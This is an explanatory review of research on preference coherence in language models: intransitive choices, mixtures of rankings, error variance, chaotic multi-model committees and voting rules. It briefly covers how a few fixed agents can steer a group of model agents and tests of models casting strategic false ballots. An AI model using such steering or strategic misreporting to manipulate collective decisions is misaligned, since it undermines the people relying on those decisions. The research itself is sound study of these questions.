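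The real shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones in nearly every case. This result also held when the researchers analysed each wording and order separately. The typical excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points, for one model's answers about city populations, to 9.2 points, for another's answers to the moral dilemmas. In one inconsistent set of choices, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

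A language model could have a single ranking even if this null model is ruled out. It might answer less reliably when two options differ in many ways, whereas the null model assumes that noise is the same in every comparison. The test also uses an item's average win rate to approximate its underlying score. With this many answers, the test could detect small errors in the approximation and count them as violations.

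### Several rankings in one model

Chawla and colleagues' own explanation is that a model contains several rankings. They fitted a *mixture*, in which the model draws one ranking at random each time it has to choose. If that ranking gives the two options scores of a and b, the probability of choosing the first option is

α/2 + (1 − α) × eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ),

where α is the chance that the model tosses a coin instead of using its scores. Each ranking has its own scores, its own α and its own probability of being drawn.

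The paper calls this a "parliament of thoughts" and compares it with voting, but in a mixture each choice follows only the one ranking that is drawn. If a model drew equally often from the rankings of the rover's three modules, it would choose the road over the shore, the shore over the ravine, and the ravine over the road, each two-thirds of the time. A rover that decided by majority vote would make all three choices every time.

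Asking the same questions repeatedly can therefore distinguish a mixture from a vote. A ranking can agree with at most two of the three choices in a cycle, so in any mixture of rankings the probabilities of those choices add up to at most 2, whereas for the voting rover they add up to 3.

Chawla and colleagues counted rankings by weight: one ranking that always decides counts as 1, and two equally likely rankings count as 2. The table shows the results for the moral dilemmas and how far each model's shortfalls exceeded those of the null model when wording and order were fixed.

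| Model | Excess shortfall (percentage points) | Effective number of rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.3 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.6 | 1.93 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 9.2 | 2.43 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.9 | 2.81 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 8.6 | 2.85 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.6 | 3.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 7.8 | 4.89 |

Gemma 4 violates strong stochastic transitivity by more than GPT-OSS does, yet the method finds only one ranking in Gemma 4 and almost four in GPT-OSS. So at least Gemma 4's violations must come from something other than a mixture of rankings.

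The higher counts are also the least certain. The method allowed at most five rankings, so DeepSeek-R1's 4.89 is almost at the limit. Chawla and colleagues checked the method on artificial data generated from one, two, three or five rankings. It worked well up to three but less well with five, especially when the rankings resembled one another. It also failed when most answers were random. Four of the 29 fits, including the one for Qwen 2.5 in the table, didn't settle on a reliable result.

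When the researchers held back some pairs and predicted them from the rest, the mixture usually did at least as well as a single ranking. It helped most on the moral dilemmas and the half-lives, and little or not at all on jokes and city populations.

But a mixture of rankings can fit a model's choices well even if the rankings don't reflect different values. DeepSeek-R1 placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings, which together had 41 per cent of the weight, and 41st in the most common one. The model is confused about a fact and presumably doesn't have competing goals about how many people live in Denver, but its confusion has the same statistical form as a moral disagreement. As with other attempts to infer an agent's parts from its behaviour, a description that fits the choices may not match anything inside the agent.

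### Moral principles and the order of the options

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter test. Five models read short descriptions of wrongdoing and chose the worse of two acts. Each act violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for others' physical well-being. The researchers used six groups of seven acts, from most to least severe, and presented every pair within each group in both orders, which produced 60 sets of 21 comparisons. They read each model's probabilities directly instead of sampling answers, so sampling noise can't explain the results.

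In 36 of the 60 sets, one ranking matched the model's more probable answer to all 21 questions. That is far more than expected by chance, since only 0.24 per cent of the possible answer patterns for seven options are transitive. GPT-5.2 had such a ranking in ten of its twelve sets. But only eight of the 60 sets had a ranking that the model followed with at least 90 per cent probability on every pair, and six of those came from GPT-5.2.

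A mixture of rankings did worse, fitting only 13 of the 60 sets and none of those for Llama 4 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. This seems to contradict Chawla and colleagues because the two papers set different standards. Chawla and colleagues compared a mixture's predictions with those of a single ranking, so the mixture could do better without fitting perfectly. Wasson and colleagues required some combination of the 5,040 possible rankings to reproduce all 21 probabilities almost exactly. They also tested each order separately, while Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixture to answers from both orders and all four wordings together. Some of the rankings in that mixture may therefore reflect different wordings.

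Reversing the order of the options changed either the model's ranking of the principles or the way its choices failed to form a ranking in 26 of 30 cases. For one group of acts, Grok treated physical harm as the worst violation with the options in one order and as the second least serious with the order reversed.

Position bias can create a cycle even in a model with a single ranking. Suppose a model gives A, B and C scores of 0, 1 and 2, and adds 1.5 to whichever option comes first. If the options always appear in alphabetical order, the model chooses A over B by 1.5 to 1, B over C by 2.5 to 2, and C over A by 2 to 1.5. Averaging the scores over both orders would cancel the bonus and recover the ranking C, B, A.

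Fixing the order therefore doesn't rule out position bias, either in this experiment or in Chawla and colleagues' separate analysis of each order. Their main analysis combined both orders, which makes it less vulnerable to a constant bonus for one position but more vulnerable to differences between wordings.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's twelve sets, four of the five models had a clean ranking, with physical harm first and disloyalty last, and a mixture fitted all four. Gemini's average passed the mixture test even though none of its separate sets did. Wasson and colleagues call the averaged ranking an artefact, because for these four models it didn't match the ranking in any single set. That may be too harsh, since some of the improvement could come from cancelling position bias, which would reveal a real preference. But they averaged over both orders and all six levels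 of severity at once, so the result doesn't separate these effects.

Averaging two sets of choices can also create a cycle, even when each set fits a ranking. The same paper gives an example, which we can apply to the rover's routes.

| | First set | Second set | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| road over shore | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| shore over ravine | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| road over ravine | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.45 |

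On average, the model chooses the road over the shore, the shore over the ravine, and the ravine over the road. A researcher who averages a model's answers is aggregating them, and the result can mislead in the same way as a vote.

### Why randomness is different from a cycle

Some research uses "incoherent" to mean unpredictable rather than cyclic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, wanted to know whether capable models will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They split a model's error into two parts:

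error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another when it repeats the same task. The paper defines *error-incoherence* as variance divided by total error.

For example, suppose the correct answer to a question is A, and a model answers A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. Each answer can be written as a list with a 1 for the option chosen and 0 for the others, so the correct answer is (1, 0, 0) and the model's average answer is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). The bias term is the squared distance between them, 0.375. A wrong answer is at a squared distance of 2 from the correct one, so the average error is 1. The variance is the remaining 0.625, and error-incoherence is 62.5 per cent. A model that always answered B would have a larger average error, but its error-incoherence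 would be zero.

Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version of this measure based on logarithms of probabilities, and found similar patterns with other versions. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The share of a model's error that came from variance grew as the model reasoned longer or took more actions.

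Harder questions usually take longer, which could explain this pattern, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more erratic but about equally accurate. Giving models a larger reasoning budget had a much weaker effect, slightly reducing error-incoherence in all but Claude Sonnet 4. Attempts that happen to run long may be ones in which the model's reasoning has gone off track.

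Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions and tended to have higher error-incoherence on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger versions had less bias and less variance, but bias fell faster. Variance therefore made up a larger share of the remaining error, so the models became more incoherent by this measure even as they became more accurate.

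Averaging several attempts, known as *ensembling*, divided the variance by the number of attempts and left bias unchanged. In the example above, averaging five answers would cut the variance from 0.625 to 0.125 and error-incoherence to 25 per cent. Hägele and colleagues note that ensembling is often impractical for an agent acting in the world, because the agent can't undo its actions and try again.

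They conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. But the tasks they measured had known correct answers and, in their view, well-chosen training objectives. They accept that a badly chosen objective would add bias, which might dominate as models improved.

Variance and cycles are separate problems. The rover's majority votes form a cycle even though they never vary, and a model that picks at random between two equally good answers varies without forming a cycle.

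Ensembling can even make a cycle more likely. The model that draws one of the three modules' rankings for each choice gives answers that form a cycle a third of the time if it answers each of the three questions about the rover's routes once. If someone asks each question 11 times and keeps the most common answer, the results form a cycle about 68 per cent of the time. With enough repetitions, they almost always will.

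### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the studies' different criteria for coherence. The table applies three of the conditions to three imaginary models, using the percentage of the time each model chooses one route over another.

| | Wavering model | Uneven model | Divided model |
|---|---|---|---|
| road over shore | 70 | 100 | 67 |
| shore over ravine | 80 | 100 | 67 |
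| road over ravine | 60 | 60 | 33 |
| One ranking gives the likelier answer to every question | yes | yes | no |
| Strong stochastic transitivity holds | no | no | no |
| A mixture of rankings fits | yes | no | yes |

Buchanan and Foster's test would find no cycle in the wavering or uneven model. With enough data, Chawla and colleagues' test could find evidence against a single ranking in all three models. One study can therefore find high predictive accuracy and another significant violations, and both results can be correct, even for the same model.

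The studies also treat position and wording differently. Buchanan and Foster cancelled position bias before looking for cycles and found few, while Wasson and colleagues left it in and found many more failures. Ajayi and colleagues balanced the two orders but still found reversals, so a constant preference for the first option can't explain their results. Their many model-written statements might still have contained small differences in phrasing that affected the answers.

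Subject matter probably explains much of the rest. Comparing portfolios means weighing two numbers, whereas the people in the moral dilemmas differed in age, sex, profession and whether they were obeying the law. A model's choice might depend mostly on age in one comparison and on profession in the next, much as May's students could end up with circular preferences by choosing whichever candidate won on more qualities. This could happen in a transformer because the input text affects how much influence each circuit has.

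Chawla and colleagues' results fit this explanation reasonably well. With wording and order fixed, all seven models had larger excess shortfalls on the moral dilemmas than on city populations, which involve only one quantity. But the shortfalls were often large for half-lives too, which also involve only one quantity, so ignorance seems to matter as well as complexity.

These experiments suggest that, for many models, a single ranking of the options predicts average choices well, particularly when the options differ in a few clear ways. It predicts individual answers less well, and a user normally sees only one answer, to one wording, with the options in one order. None of the experiments shows that a model chooses by an internal vote.

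## How stable are committees made of language models?

An observer can see the parts of a committee of language models. Each member is a separate model that can state its preferences in every round, and an engineer wrote the rule that combines them. The engineer can replace a member, change the rule, or rerun a discussion from the same starting point. Nobody can run such experiments on a legislature, and they are hard to run on the circuits inside a single network. Developers already build these committees, mostly because they expect several models to catch one another's mistakes.

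### Small differences that grow

*Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, 2026) tests whether a committee reaches the same decision each time it discusses a question. Five models discussed each of 12 policy questions for 20 rounds. The questions covered subjects such as immigration, health and climate, and each had three options. In every round, each model wrote an argument and stated how strongly it favoured each option. The researchers averaged these preferences to track the committee's position.

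Shimao and colleagues ran each committee about 20 times and calculated D(t), the average distance between the positions of two runs after t rounds. A *Lyapunov exponent*, λ, describes how fast such a distance grows. If D(t) is proportional to e^(λt), runs that start close together separate exponentially when λ is positive and converge when it is negative. They estimated λ from the slope of log D(t) between rounds 3 and 20.

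The table shows their results for one health question. Some committees had assigned roles, namely a chair and advocates for welfare, rights, equity and security. The last column shows the growth each λ implies over those 17 rounds.

| Committee | λ | Growth in distance |
|---|---|---|
| one model, no roles | 0.022 | 1.5 times |
| one model, assigned roles | 0.054 | 2.5 times |
| mixed models, no roles | 0.095 | 5.0 times |
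| mixed models, assigned roles | 0.052 | 2.4 times |

Assigning roles and mixing models each made the runs separate faster, but doing both had less effect than mixing models alone. λ measures how fast the gap between runs grows, not how large it is, so a committee whose runs differed widely from the start could still have a low λ. The gap also can't grow forever, because preferences over three options can only be so far apart. Shimao and colleagues don't claim to have proved chaos in the mathematical sense.

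The models in the table ran on their providers' servers, where identical requests can produce different answers even at settings meant to prevent this. The researchers therefore ran a second set of committees on their own hardware, where repeated runs matched exactly. They then wrote 20 versions of the question that changed the wording or formatting but kept all the facts and options. The runs still diverged on nearly all 12 questions, and the final decision often changed. The wording usually mattered less when the models each gave one independent judgment instead of discussing the question, so discussion seems to amplify differences that the wording introduces.

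Two changes reduced the divergence. Removing the chair's role lowered λ on all five questions tested, although the evidence was strong on only two. On the health question, removing any other single role made little difference or raised λ. Showing members only the last three arguments instead of the last 15 lowered λ on all four questions tested, presumably because an accidental difference had fewer chances to influence later arguments.

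Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, looked for where runs split. When two words are almost tied, a tiny disturbance can change which one is chosen, even by a model that always picks its highest-scoring next word. The researchers disturbed a model's internal state at selected words. At near-ties, 604 of 5,120 trials changed the text within the next ten words, compared with none of 2,560 trials where one word was clearly ahead. They then let the committee continue from 15 of the changed texts. Four led to different preferences or a different decision, and three of the 15 runs ended with a different final decision. Because the researchers chose these 15 cases, the results show that one word can affect the outcome but don't show how often this happens.

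### Two meanings of "chaos"

These committees' preferences change during the discussion without anyone having to steer them. This makes their sensitivity different from the "chaos" in McKelvey's theorem, where preferences stay fixed and an agenda setter chooses the votes.

Either kind of instability can occur without the other. The rover that paid for three swaps has a majority cycle, but the same offers produce the same swaps every time. Slightly changing a module's scores has no effect unless it changes the module's ranking. Another committee might unanimously choose one option, then unanimously choose a different one when run again with a trivial change of wording. No majority would overturn either decision, but an observer couldn't have predicted which one the committee would make.

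The two problems also need different tests. A researcher can find a majority cycle by recording the members' rankings at one moment and comparing the options in pairs. About 6.9 per cent of five-member committees would have a cycle if each member ranked three options at random. Finding sensitivity requires repeating the discussion from slightly different starting points. Shimao and colleagues tracked an average of the members' preferences. This average can't cycle at any one moment, so majority cycles don't explain the divergence they measured.

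A remedy for majority cycles may not reduce the influence of early arguments, or vice versa. Shortening the members' memory leaves a majority cycle intact if their rankings stay the same. Restricting proposals can stop the cycle, but an early argument may still influence everyone who reads it.

### Consistent parts, inconsistent whole

Some systems avoid discussion by sending each part of a question to a different model. Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, showed that the models' answers can then contradict each other, even when each is reasonable by itself. For example, one model might give the Republican candidate a 0.6 chance of winning an election while another gives the Democrat 0.6. Those probabilities add up to 1.2, so they can't both be right.

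In one of Kotawala's examples, four models each estimated the chance that the largest US stock-market flotation by an AI start-up in 2026 would come from a different part of the industry. Exactly one of the four categories had to be right, so the estimates should have added up to 1, but they added up to 2.50. A system that bought all four bets at those prices would pay 2.50 and get back 1. It would lose 1.50 whatever happened, much as the rover lost charge by accepting three swaps.

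Kotawala measured inconsistency as the distance from the estimates to the nearest consistent set. In this example, subtracting 0.375 from each of the four estimates gives that set, so the distance is √(4 × 0.375²), or 0.75.

The main experiment used 469 sets of linked questions and randomly divided each set among four models in four different ways, which produced 1,876 groups of estimates.

| Link between the questions | Groups with inconsistent estimates |
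|---|---|
| exactly one of the outcomes will happen | 94% |
| one outcome is the opposite of the other | 66% |
| A, B, and "A or B" | 43% |
| A, B, and "A and B" | 33% |

Kotawala had first made each model's answers to a whole set consistent with one another, so all the inconsistency came from combining different models' answers. Better models made the inconsistencies smaller but no less frequent. With a stronger panel, the average distance fell from 0.118 to 0.072, but 97.8 per cent of the groups in the first category were still inconsistent.

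Kotawala estimated the cost by simulating 1,770 bets that divided a stake among outcomes in proportion to the estimates. Correcting the estimates first raised the logarithm of the payoff by 0.115 per bet on average, equivalent to a payoff about 12 per cent higher. On the 1,252 bets with exactly one winning outcome, the gain was 0.168, but it fell to 0.006 when the betting rule included its own correction.

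These figures may overstate the harm done by inconsistency. When only one outcome can happen, dividing a stake in proportion to the estimates already rescales them to add up to 1. Kotawala's correction instead subtracts the same amount from each estimate (unless that would make one negative). This shifts more of the stake to the favourite, so some of the gain may come from bolder bets rather than from greater consistency.

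Kotawala compared four repairs on sets where exactly one outcome would happen. The first two rows cover 30 sets and the last two cover 100.

| Repair | Average distance before | Average distance after | Sets still above 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| give each model web search results | 0.260 | 0.283 | 87% |
| tell each model about the whole set | 0.260 | 0.066 | 53% |
| ask another model to reconcile the estimates | 0.214 | 0.028 | 15% |
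| calculate the nearest consistent set | 0.214 | 0 | 0% |

The calculation takes about a millisecond, but someone must first specify how the questions are linked. If the models communicate in ordinary prose, those links may never appear explicitly. Another solution is to have every model answer every question and average the results, which takes four times as many answers with four models. If each model's estimates add up to 1, so does their average. Neither method makes the estimates accurate, since a consistent set of probabilities can still be badly wrong.

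### Stable in the wrong place

A group can also settle firmly on a position that its members don't favour. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated groups of 50 copies of the same model. At each step, one copy saw the opinions of the other 49 and chose between two opinions, with no memory of earlier steps. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, on subjects from gun control to cats and dogs.

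They described the group's position by m, the share supporting A minus the share supporting B. For almost every model and pair, the probability that a copy chose A closely followed

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

Here β measures how strongly the model follows the majority, and h measures how far it leans towards A. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. A large group settles at a position m where its members' next choices leave m unchanged, which requires m = tanh[β(m + h)].

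Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. When the others are evenly split, a copy chooses A about 60 per cent of the time. The group has two stable positions, one with almost 99 per cent supporting A and another with more than 96 per cent supporting B. If fewer than about 40 per cent support A at the start, the group will tend to move to the stable majority for B. With β still at 2, h would have to exceed about 0.27 to eliminate that position.

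Groups of Gemma 3 27B agents had two stable positions on more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs, compared with about 60 per cent for a Gemini model and 30 per cent for a ChatGPT model. De Marzo and colleagues also added 35 agents that never changed their opinion to a group of 50. The group switched sides and did not switch back when the researchers removed the newcomers. For some opinion pairs, newcomers numbering less than 10 per cent of the group would be enough. An outsider could therefore steer such a group without controlling which options it considers.

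In this work, "misaligned" means only that a group holds the opposite opinion from the one it would reach after starting evenly split, whether or not that opinion is harmful. The copies also exchanged no arguments. The experiment still shows that a stable goal is not necessarily a good one, because the same members under the same procedure can remain at either of two opposite positions.

### What happens when the rules change

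Several experiments have varied the rules of model committees, though most measured whether the group answered questions correctly. In *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues compared seven decision rules in groups of three. Voting did better than requiring agreement on reasoning questions, by an average of 13.2 percentage points, but worse on factual ones, by 2.8 points. Approval voting, in which members may support as many answers as they like, failed to produce a decision 59 per cent of the time because members often approved everything.

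Speaking order also affects which answer a committee adopts. In *When Order Matters* (2026), Xu, Hooi and Qiao put one strong model in a group with two copies of a weaker one. When the two sides initially disagreed and the group adopted one side's answer, it chose the strong model's 79.8 per cent of the time if that model spoke first and 58.8 per cent if it spoke last. Accuracy fell less, from 68.8 to 66.4 per cent. Telling the strong model to be less agreeable recovered almost half of its lost influence.

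The effect of a rule can depend on the models that follow it. Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026), in *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, organised models into structures based on seven historical governments. The structure based on Tang dynasty China, in which a reviewer could send plans back for revision, had the highest success rate of the seven with one model (88.2 per cent) and the lowest with another (27.2 per cent). If the reviewer keeps rejecting plans, such a group can use up all its steps without acting.

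Two simulations resemble politics more closely. In *LLM Economist* (2025), model agents elected someone to set taxes each year. In a group of three, two agents repeatedly elected each other at the third's expense, while in a group of 100 the leader changed almost every year. That turnover might reflect a majority cycle, but each leader's taxes also changed the agents' circumstances. *PoliticalSim* (Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a legislature whose committees could kill or rescale bills. Removing the committee stage reversed the outcome for 18 per cent of bills. Removing the budget bureau reversed nearly as many, 16 per cent, so some of these reversals may just be variation between runs.

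*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on proposal rights. Three copies of a model each represented a different group, and one copy chose the only plan that would go to a vote. If the plan failed, every group received a fallback payoff. The copies played each of 12 games with conflicting interests twice under majority voting and twice under a unanimity rule. Under majority voting, they passed 15 of 24 plans, all of which left one group worse off than the fallback. Under unanimity, they passed only two of 24, and both benefited everyone.

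A later set of 60 games, played with a different model, shows why vetoes led to so few agreements. The table gives the payoffs in one of these games.

| Plan | Proposer | Second member | Third member |
|---|---|---|---|
| fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| second member's request | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| proposer's offer | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| another available plan | 57 | 47 | 50 |

The second member vetoed the offer, so everyone received the fallback. A proposer that looked ahead would have offered the last plan and received 57. Under unanimity, only six of the 60 games ended in an agreement that benefited everyone. When the researcher also showed proposers how many groups each plan would benefit, the number rose to 31. Theories of agenda control usually assume that the setter can work out which proposals will pass, but these proposers often didn't.

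### A direct test of structure-induced equilibrium

None of these experiments tests whether limits on proposals can stabilise a group whose majority preferences would otherwise cycle. Ali's games allow one final offer, so nobody can challenge the result. The bills in *PoliticalSim* vary only in scale, which makes majority cycles unlikely.

A direct test could use the rover's three modules, giving each model a payoff that falls with distance from its assigned ideal point, (0, 0), (4, 1) or (1, 5). Before each vote, the model would see its payoffs from the current outcome and the proposal. Models can compare such payoffs and vote accordingly. In Ali's 60 games, played both with and without the extra information, members approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the member who stood to lose vetoed each of the other 83.

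The researcher would then change only the proposal rule. The group should settle at (1, 1) if members may change one setting at a time, at (1, 5) if only the curiosity member may propose, and never settle if anyone may propose anything. Voting would have to continue long after the group first seemed to settle, because the prediction is about whether an outcome survives further challenges.

In half the groups, members should vote without seeing one another's messages, which would help separate the effects of the voting rule from those of conversation. The researcher would also need to know whether members consider only the immediate choice or look ahead. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) describes a related test of whether a model can find a false ballot that improves its result.

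If groups with unrestricted proposals also settled near the centre, as human committees did in the laboratory, stability would not require limits on proposals. If those groups kept changing their choices while the restricted groups settled, the researcher could then let members vote on the proposal rule itself. This would test Riker's objection that instability over outcomes returns as instability over rules.
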